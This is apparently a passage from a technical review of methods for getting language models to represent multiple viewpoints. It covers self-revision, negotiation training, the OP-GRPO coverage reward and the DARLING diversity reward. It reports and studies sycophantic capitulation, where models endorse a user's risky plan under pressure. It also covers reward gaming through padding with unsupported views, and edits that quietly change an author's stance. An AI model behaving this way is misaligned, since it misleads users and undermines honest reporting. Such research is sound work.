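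Liu and colleagues call their 9,662 questions controversial, but the published examples include how to steal from a cash register and how to rob a bank, where agreement is the right result. On a contested question, the same procedure would probably remove views. The agents are numbered but have no assigned values, so they differ only in what they remember. The researchers write that each stored answer reflects "a group consensus rather than an individual opinion", and they warn that such simulations may mostly reproduce mainstream judgments. They show that their data are diverse, but they measure only the verbs and objects in the instructions. A model that gives only one view per question could pass every test in the table.

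### Acting out the consequences of an answer

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes MATRIX, a system that gets more specific criticism of a model's answer by having the model play the people the answer would affect. Given a user's request and its own first response, the model creates up to four roles, including the user and other people in the scene, and splits the response into steps. The user's character carries out the steps, and the other characters react. A "social modulator", which is the same model with different instructions, rejects impossible actions, decides which characters notice each event, and records what harm each action might do. After at most twelve interactions, the modulator summarizes the consequences, and the model uses this summary to criticize and revise its response.

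A 30-billion-parameter model using MATRIX beat the same model using fixed principles in 80% to 94% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, on four datasets of mostly harmful requests. Pang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give the improved answers without running a simulation.

One side experiment with MATRIX gives a reason to keep the intermediate steps in a revision sequence. Before fine-tuning, the model with MATRIX won 92.0% of comparisons with the plain model. After fine-tuning on revised answers to harmful requests alone, it won 89.3% without the MATRIX simulation, but only 21.4% with it. Adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data raised the win rate with MATRIX to 63.3%, and adding the simulated dialogues as well raised it to 95.6%. Training on finished answers alone had apparently damaged the model's ability to improve an answer.

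More roles also led to more harmless responses, which the researchers credit to the wider range of viewpoints. But MATRIX uses those viewpoints only for criticism and produces a single answer. The theoretical analysis doesn't account for diversity either. It gives a condition under which MATRIX is at least as likely as fixed principles to produce a response from the set $\mathcal{O}^+$ of harmless and helpful responses. For a contested question, this set could contain several stances, and a method that always produced the same one would score as well as one that produced them all.

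### Pairs that teach quality and pairs that teach a side

The choice of which versions to compare determines what a model learns from them. As an illustration, take four stances on the death penalty: courts should use it for murder, they should use it only for the worst crimes such as terrorist attacks, they should suspend it until wrongful convictions are rarer, or the state should abolish it. A model writes a draft for each stance and revises it twice. This gives twelve texts and 66 possible pairs:

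| Texts in the pair | Pairs | What a preference between them teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the same stance | 12 | Quality |
| Final versions of two stances | 6 | A preference among stances |
| Other versions of two stances | 48 | A mixture of both |

Each of the four stances has three versions, which form three pairs, so there are 12 within-stance pairs. If the later version in each pair is better, a model can learn from these pairs to argue each case well. The final versions of the four stances form six more pairs. The two texts in each of these should be about equally good, so a rater's choice between them mostly reflects their opinion of the death penalty. Training on these six pairs can make the model favor one stance almost every time, even if only a small majority of raters preferred it.

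Within-stance pairs are safer because a reward model learns only from differences between scores. Let $r_{s,v}$ be the score of version $v$ of stance $s$. Adding a constant $c_s$ to every version of a stance leaves the differences within that stance unchanged:

$$(r_{s,3} + c_s) - (r_{s,1} + c_s) = r_{s,3} - r_{s,1}.$$

No rater compared two stances, so the 12 pairs contain no direct information about which stance is better. A reward model still has to score every text, and it will use whatever distinguishes later versions from earlier ones. If the revisions always add caveats, it may learn to score caveats highly and therefore favor the more cautious stances.

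Liu and colleagues' loss does not prevent comparisons between stances. If a batch contained the four final versions, training would make the top-rated stance more probable and push the others' probabilities below it by a margin that depends on the ratings. Filling each batch with versions of one stance would avoid this.

Comparisons across stances are useful when the prompt names a stance. If a user asks for the case for abolition, the abolitionist answer should be ranked above the other three. Repeating this for each stance gives 12 more pairs, which train the model to take the requested side without favoring any side by default.

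### Whether revised answers stay apart

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) applies revision to real disagreements. The researchers generated 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating, and wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one who follows rules strictly and one who improvises. Two copies of Qwen3-14B each take one persona from a pair and exchange proposals for up to seven turns, and then one of them writes up the solution. This improves on the earlier simulations because the questions involve a conflict of values and the participants start from different positions. The researchers report that training made the model much better at resolving conflicts.

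The reward, however, favors a single answer. A judge model scores the solution from 0 to 5, but the reward is zero if the two sides haven't agreed after seven turns. The researchers train with GRPO on eight dialogues at a time. Suppose six dialogues end in agreement and earn a reward of 4, and two end in a well-argued disagreement and earn 0. GRPO then assigns each agreement an advantage of about +0.6 and each disagreement about −1.7, so the model learns to avoid even reasonable disagreement. Rewarding only agreement makes sense when two people have to decide who gets the last ventilator, but not when the goal is a dataset with several answers to each question. A developer could still collect the opening proposals as separate drafts.

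None of these three studies counted the views in a set of answers before and after revision, and there appears to be no published count of this kind for any training pipeline. The closest evidence is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which students had written in 2021 and revised after comments from an expert. They gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then turned all the essays into vectors. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, into a region with no human essays, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

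The essays could all move in the same direction without becoming more alike, because if each moved by the same amount, the distances between them would stay the same. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that the revised essays were less diverse, but vectors reflect style as well as opinion, so this result doesn't show how many views were lost.

Their examples show that editing can change a stance. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. This edit turned a doubt about whether the cars are worthwhile into a condition for adopting them. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that models tend to write in a more positive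 tone than people, and that this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

The students and the models worked from the same comments, so the difference between their revisions can't be due to the critic. A developer therefore has to check the rewriting as well as the criticism.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The result fits the worry that revision leads to hedged answers, but it doesn't show that the model caused the hedging.

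### Good reasons and pressure

A change of position during revision can be legitimate. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) distinguishes principled revision, which responds to a new argument, new evidence or a neglected value, from giving in to pressure. In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model explains the risk, the user replies "Just confirm I should do this", and the model endorses the plan. The researchers call this capitulation because the user gave no new reason.

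Their Pluralistic Repair Score averages the product of three numbers over all the responses that follow such pressure:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T_P|}\sum_{t \in T_P} S_t \, G_t \, \tilde R_t$$

$T_P$ is the set of these responses. $S_t$ is 1 if the response states that its perspective is partial, and $G_t$ is 1 if it names the opposing view or evidence. $\tilde R_t$ is 1 for a principled revision, 0.5 for a mixed one and 0 for capitulation. A response that keeps its position gets 1 if it gives a reason and 0 if it only repeats the position.

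The researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which the user makes a claim and then insists on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73.2% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Human coders judged 49.1% of Sonnet's revisions to be capitulation and 18.4% to be principled. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62.3% and 11.2%. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so some of the movement towards the user was probably harmless. Both models are also well behind current ones.

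The published scores, 0.21 for Sonnet and 0.14 for GPT-4o, are less reliable. Each conversation has only one response to pressure, and none of the three factors can exceed 1, so the average score can't be higher than the average of $S_t$. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that only 11.6% of Sonnet's second responses admitted a partial perspective, so Sonnet's score should be at most 0.116. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong or follow a different definition.

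The distinction between pressure and reasons is useful for revision data, where the critic takes the place of the user. A critic who writes "This is too harsh, tone it down" is applying pressure, while one who writes "This ignores people who were executed and later found innocent" is giving a reason. The researchers required coders to quote a passage from the response before calling a revision principled, and a developer could similarly require a quotation from the criticism for every substantial change.

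Filtering on the whole score would be a mistake, though, because it would favor answers that resemble overviews. A well-argued case for retribution that mentions no other view has $G_t = 0$ and therefore scores zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn against training on the score directly. A model could learn to add empty phrases about other perspectives, or to reject good evidence in order to look principled.

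### What the critic must hold fixed

For within-stance pairs, the critic has to keep both the stance and the main reason for it. If a draft defends execution as "an eye for an eye" and the revision defends it as a deterrent, the stance is the same but the revision has removed one of the acceptable answers. The critic should also keep the strength of the claim, as the essay on self-driving cars shows. It can ask for corrected facts, clearer steps and better replies to objections.

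Drafts are most likely to drift from their original stance when they reply to objections. Suppose the critic tells the author of the first stance that courts sometimes convict innocent people. The author could keep the stance by requiring stronger proof before any execution. If the author instead concludes that executions should stop until courts make fewer mistakes, the revision takes the third stance. That may be a principled change, but the two versions no longer form a within-stance pair. A similar problem arises if a draft supports execution because it is cheaper and the critic shows that it isn't. The developer should then end the sequence or record a change of view, rather than let the model substitute a different reason.

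A biased critic can do damage through small changes that add up. Suppose a scale runs from 1 (abolish) to 7 (execute), and the critic's bias towards balance moves each draft 30% of the way to 4 at every revision. Drafts that started at 1 and 7 are at about 2.5 and 5.5 after two revisions, and 3.5 and 4.5 after five. No single step is larger than 0.9 points, so comparing each version only with the previous one could miss the drift, and each version should also be compared with the first draft.

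Revision can also pull answers towards one side. MATRIX's modulator looks for harm, and the most obvious harm in a scene about an execution is the prisoner's death. It would probably criticize every draft in favor of the death penalty for defending that death, but give opposing drafts ordinary edits. A critic can also fail without changing any stance, if it gives one side better arguments and the other only advice on tone. All 12 within-stance pairs might look fine, but the final versions would differ in quality between stances, and raters could come to prefer one stance because the critic had helped it more.

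A critic who holds a view is more likely to notice when an answer states it weakly. Asking a model to play that critic is a poor substitute because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped responses. People who hold each view could compare the first and last versions of an answer without knowing which is which, then say which one states their view better and whether either fails to state it. Asking them the same questions about the full sets of first drafts and final versions would provide the missing count of views before and after revision.

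## Rewarding responses that cover many views

Even if a developer has a good answer for every view, a user who wants to see the whole debate needs those answers in one response. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on news articles and social media posts from the left, center and right of US politics. Each of these "community models" comments on the user's question, and a main model, such as ChatGPT, uses the six comments to write a single response.

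They measured coverage on ValuePrism, a dataset that lists the values at stake in everyday moral situations. They used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to count how many of the listed values each response expressed. The merged responses covered 28% more values than the best alternative when Llama 2 was the main model, and 50% more when ChatGPT was. The alternatives included asking the main model to reflect diverse values. With ChatGPT, the merged responses still covered only 29% of the listed values. Coverage rose to 38% when the researchers added community models they had trained on texts about the cultures of different continents.

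Some of the gap in coverage comes from merging. On average, only 51% of the comments were recognizable in the final response, and about a third of the response's sentences came from the main model alone.

The system also takes a lot of computation to use, because seven models have to generate text for every question. Feng and colleagues argue that a few 7-billion-parameter models add little computation when the main model has hundreds of billions of parameters. That is fair for large main models, but the six community models have about 42 billion parameters together, several times as many as a small main model. The design does let a developer add a missing community later without retraining anything else. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that no way of weighting the components can recover a perspective missing from all of them.

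### Training one model to cover the views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic try to get this breadth from a single model without asking it for several perspectives. Their method, OP-GRPO, is a version of GRPO that rewards responses for covering many views. It needs a list of views for each question, a way to recognize those views in a response, and a rule for calculating the reward from the views recognized.

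The lists come from ValuePrism, a dataset of about 31,000 situations, each paired with values, rights and duties and a sentence explaining how each one applies. Many of these overlap. An objection to theft can appear both as a right to property and as a duty not to steal, so a response that made the point only once would seem to have missed a view.

Fu and colleagues removed such duplicates in two steps. They first used a small sentence model to turn each explanation into a vector, and flagged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.65. They then had Qwen3-14B judge three times whether the explanations in each flagged pair were the same, and deleted one if at least two of the three judgments were yes. On 100 pairs that people had labeled, Qwen3-14B's judgments matched the labels 90.5% of the time.

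The researchers removed duplicate perspectives, then dropped the 247 situations with only one or two left. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote new perspectives to bring the total to five, and people reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The share of situations without duplicates rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

The researchers trained another sentence model to recognize listed views when they are worded differently. They used 15,328 triplets, each containing a perspective, a restatement of it and a different perspective. Training moves each perspective closer to its restatement and further from the different perspective. A generated view can match a listed one, called a reference, if their similarity is at least 0.70.

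A vague sentence can resemble several references. "Punishment must be just" is close to both "murderers deserve to die" and "the state must not execute an innocent person", although it states neither. The program therefore lets each generated view match at most one reference, and each reference at most one view. It matches the most similar pair, removes both sentences, and repeats this until no remaining pair reaches the threshold.

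This procedure can miss matches. Suppose view A has a similarity of 0.90 to reference 1 and 0.85 to reference 2, while view B has 0.80 to reference 1 and 0.40 to reference 2. The program pairs A with reference 1, which leaves B without a match. Pairing A with reference 2 and B with reference 1 would have given two matches.

In a test on paraphrased references, the trained sentence model found all the right matches in 94.4% of cases. An untrained model did so in 90.9% of cases with the one-to-one rule and 72.8% without it, so the rule helped more than the training. Qwen3-8B, used as a judge, had 81.6% accuracy on the same task and took about 16 times as long. The test is probably easier than real use, because a model in training doesn't write paraphrases of the references.

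Before reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 16,000 example responses that Qwen3-14B had written from the reference lists. Each example states the perspectives one by one in a block, then summarizes them in prose. The coverage reward depends only on the block, although the summary is meant for the user.

### What the reward pays for

Let $r_{\text{cov}}$ be the share of references that the response matches, and $r_{\text{uniq}}$ the share of its views that don't repeat another of its views. With the researchers' weights, the reward is

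$$R = 1.5\,r_{\text{cov}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is up to 0.2 for keeping the required structure. Suppose a question has five references. A response in the right format states six views, five of them distinct, and matches three references. Its reward is

$$1.5 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.2 = 0.90 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.35.$$

In the actual training, Fu and colleagues apply the weights in steps, so that small changes in similarity don't change the reward:

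| Share of references matched | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Under 20% | 0.3 |
| 20% to under 40% | 0.6 |
| 40% to under 60% | 0.9 |
| 60% to under 80% | 1.2 |
| 80% or more | 1.5 |

The uniqueness reward is 0.3 if no view repeats another, 0.2 if more than 80% of the views are distinct, 0.1 if more than 60% are, and 0 otherwise. The example response now earns 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6.

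Because the reward rises in steps, a response that matches four of five references already gets the full 1.5, and matching the fifth adds nothing. With ten references, a model can leave out two without lowering its reward. It will probably leave out the views that are hardest for it to produce, which is where a coverage reward is most needed.

### Padding

A reward for coverage alone encourages padding, since one more view can gain a match and can't lose one. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B without the uniqueness reward. After about 20 training steps, its responses kept getting longer, while those of the model with the uniqueness reward settled at a stable length. They also tried different weights:

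| Coverage weight to uniqueness weight | Entailment score, 5 references | Entailment score, 10 references | Distinct views, 5 references | Distinct views, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uniqueness reward | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| 5 to 1 (chosen) | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The padded responses expressed no more of the references than the shorter ones did. A heavier uniqueness weight reduced coverage, perhaps because writing fewer views is an easy way to avoid repetition.

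About nine in ten views were still distinct without the uniqueness reward, so repetition doesn't seem to account for all the extra text. The paper doesn't say whether the rest consists of acceptable views missing from the list, views that nobody holds, or longer explanations.

The reward has no term for validity, so it gives the model no reason to leave out an unsupported view. Suppose the example response adds ten new, distinct views, none of them on the list. Coverage stays at 3/5. The share of distinct views rises from 5/6 to 15/16, which is on the same step, so the total stays at 1.6. If the list is complete, validity falls from 3/6 to 3/16. If any of the ten matched a reference, the reward would go up, so the model can guess without penalty. Length did stabilize in training, so the model didn't exploit this without limit.

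One published response, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, has this problem. It states thirteen perspectives. One is that the theft might invade the privacy of public officials, which few people would consider a reason. The response also lists both a right to property and a duty not to steal, with nearly identical explanations, although the researchers had tried to remove this kind of overlap from the data.

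### Results on two tests

The main test uses ValuePrism situations that have between five and more than ten references. Its entailment score is the average probability, out of 100, that a response expresses a reference. The other test uses the 60 OvertonBench questions, with a modified prompt for the judge. These are the results for several models:

| Model | Entailment score | Adjusted OvertonBench |
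|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for an analysis | 21.0 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, asked for several perspectives | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, trained with OP-GRPO | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
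| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the main test from 21.0 to 47.2, above the 39.2 scored by GPT-5.4, a much larger model. But the comparison favors the trained model, so its higher score may not mean that it covers more views.

One difference between the models was their instructions. The researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-8B for a single paragraph, and the trained one for a "structured comprehensive analysis" and its opinions. They asked GPT-5.4 for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, but the references are values, rights and duties. A good response to GPT-5.4's prompt would spend much of its space on history and technology, and so do badly on this test. The trained model had learned to write lists of values, rights and duties from thousands of examples. The comparison would have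 been fairer if the researchers had asked GPT-5.4 for the values, rights and duties at stake.

The results also don't include a model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples already teach the style and the kind of view that the test measures, so they could account for a good part of the gain.

Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward seems to matter, though. Qwen2.5-3B's score on questions with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4 without one-to-one matching, to 42.0 with matching but an untrained sentence model, and to 30.1 with neither matching nor a trained sentence model. The test uses an entailment model while the reward uses sentence vectors, so the gain can't come only from exploiting quirks of the sentence model.

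The measured advantage depends on which entailment model scores the responses. With the main one and a cutoff of 0.33, the trained Qwen2.5-3B passed in 73.3% of cases on questions with ten references, and Modular Pluralism passed in 49.0%. With another entailment model and a cutoff of 0.5, the figures were nearly the same, at 10.5% and 9.0%. A third entailment model, also with a cutoff of 0.5, gave 53.4% and 34.8%.

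Fu and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their claim that their models' scores fall more smoothly than the others' as the number of references grows. Between five references and more than ten, the trained Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 each lost about 22% of their score, while Modular Pluralism lost 12%.

The OvertonBench result is more informative because its questions don't come from ValuePrism and people wrote the opinions that the judge looks for. A model can't do well just by knowing what a ValuePrism list looks like. Compared with asking the model for several perspectives, training improved Llama 3.2-3B's score by 115% on the main test but by only 8% on OvertonBench. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 73% and 27%. GPT-5.4, which trailed the trained Qwen3-8B on the main test, scored 0.441 on OvertonBench, compared with 0.428 for Qwen3-8B.

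That gap is too small to rank the two models, because the automated judge in the original OvertonBench study was sometimes off by much more for a single model. OP-GRPO therefore appears to bring a small model to about the level of a much larger one that has been told to give several perspectives. This is useful because most users don't ask for multiple views.

The scores still don't show how many people would feel represented. The original judge predicts whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view. Fu and colleagues instead have the judge check whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. This change is reasonable for a response that covers several views, but the new criterion is easier to meet. The scores also rely on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no participant rated the new responses.

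The trained model takes less compute to run than Modular Pluralism, though the difference is smaller than the published lengths suggest. The trained models' summaries averaged 314 to 349 tokens (words or parts of words), against 784 for Modular Pluralism's responses. But the summary counts leave out the block of perspectives that the model also has to write, which is about as long as the summary in the published examples.

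### Views that are not on the list

A language model wrote the references that Fu and colleagues call human perspectives, and people then checked them. Approving a plausible value doesn't show that anyone would raise it unprompted, and the checkers couldn't approve views the model had left out. The researchers acknowledge that the data may be biased towards the values of majority groups. Qwen3-14B also wrote some of the references and all the fine-tuning examples, so both reflect what it treats as a perspective.

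Wu and Bodhwani count the paper among the four studies that tested Overton pluralism against a human population. That description fits the paper's OvertonBench test much better than its main test.

A fixed list can also make a model worse at covering views. Suppose the list for the death penalty has five references but omits the view that only God may take a life. One response matches three references, and a second replaces one of those three with the religious objection. The first earns a coverage reward of 1.2 and the second earns 0.9, so GRPO makes the second response less probable than the first. The model would then learn to leave out an acceptable answer because it was missing from the dataset.

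Adding a validity term would discourage padding but make this problem worse. If the reward fell with every view that matched no reference, including the religious objection would lower the reward even if the model added it without dropping another view. A validity term is safe only when the list of references is nearly complete. If the list is incomplete, a developer could have people judge whether unmatched views are acceptable and add the accepted ones to the references.

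The lists could also come from people. The clusters in PluralEval contain opinions that Reddit users posted, but they cover only about 1,200 threads, while OP-GRPO used 12,000 examples for reinforcement learning. OvertonBench has only 60 questions, and a developer who trained on them would need another test.

### Rewarding differences between samples

A model trained with OP-GRPO gives much the same overview every time. For candidate sets, a developer would rather have one sample argue for retribution and the next for abolition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a reward for this kind of variety, which they call DARLING. The model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, and response $i$ earns

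$$R_i = q_i \times \frac{\text{number of other responses that differ from } i}{n-1}$$

where $q_i$ is its quality according to a reward model. A classifier that the researchers trained on human judgments decides whether two responses differ in meaning.

Suppose a model writes eight responses about the death penalty. Six are similar overviews, each with a quality of 1.0. The other two, one arguing for retribution and one for abolition, each have a quality of 0.8. If the reward is quality alone, the average is 0.95, so training favors the overviews and makes the other two less probable. DARLING multiplies each response's quality by the fraction of the other seven that differ from it. Each overview differs from only two, so it earns 1.0 × 2/7, or about 0.29. The two arguments differ from all the others, so each earns the full 0.8. The average is now about 0.41, and training favors the two arguments.

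Multiplying means that a response needs both quality and difference. A unique but incoherent rant with a quality of zero still earns zero.

The product also changes where training ends up. Take two answers A and B with qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, and let $p$ be the share of responses that give A. On average, an A response differs from a share $1-p$ of the others, so A earns $q_A(1-p)$ and B earns $q_B\,p$. Ignoring the penalty for drifting, training stops favoring either answer when these are equal, which gives

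$$p = \frac{q_A}{q_A + q_B}.$$

With qualities of 1.0 and 0.8, A gets about 56% of the responses. Under ordinary reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, it would get all of them. The split depends only on the quality scores, not on how many people hold each view. A developer who wants particular proportions would need something like stance-distribution matching.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval, a general instruction-following benchmark, and diversity by the number of distinct answers to repeated NoveltyBench prompts.

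| Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers, while DARLING kept them and improved quality further. The diversity reward explains only part of this difference, because DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny and possibly random differences in quality into large ones. With the division left in, the same diversity reward produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

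The choice of difference measure matters here as much as it did in the prompting experiments. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead, distinct answers fell to 3.59. On maths problems, models often padded their answers to earn this reward too, but with strange wording instead of extra views. They switched to another language or remarked on how hard the problem was.

That paper tests DARLING on general instructions, creative writing and maths, but not on contested questions. For those, the classifier would need to tell reasons apart, and it's unclear whether it could. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B recommended Amazon four times to someone looking for a wallet. After training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time. In arguments about the death penalty, it would be right to count two answers like the Bellroy ones as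 different, because people on the same side have different reasons. DARLING also has no list of human views, so a well-written argument that nobody believes could earn the full reward.

Several newer methods reward a group of samples for the correct answers it contains. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why this takes a special reward. When GRPO scores responses only as right or wrong, all the right ones get the same advantage, so the objective doesn't favor either a model that uses ten correct answers equally often or one that always gives the same correct answer.

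*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) divides the credit for a correct diagnosis by the number of samples that give it. If five of eight samples name one correct diagnosis, two name another and one names a third, each sample earns 1/5, 1/2 or 1 respectively. The total is 3, the number of correct diagnoses covered. Samples can't earn credit for a diagnosis that none of them contains, so the method adds a separate training signal for the missing ones. *Poly-EPO* (2026) instead scores the whole set and gives every sample in it the same reward. This suits goals that only a set can meet, but a sample that repeats another gets as much credit as one that adds something new.

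*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list several plausible answers in a single response. On medical and other factual questions, this recovered correct answers that ordinary reinforcement learning missed and used fewer tokens in total. The model's first answer was right less often than that of models trained to give only one, but this matters less when a question has no single right answer.

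The diagnosis reward would be the easiest of these to adapt to contested questions, with viewpoint clusters in place of diagnoses. Each cluster would carry one unit of reward, split among the samples that argue for it, and a view outside every cluster would receive nothing. Like DARLING, this would encourage a model to argue for different views in different samples, and the clusters would limit the reward to views that people hold. The method would still need a nearly complete set of clusters for every training question and a judge that can match each argument to its cluster.
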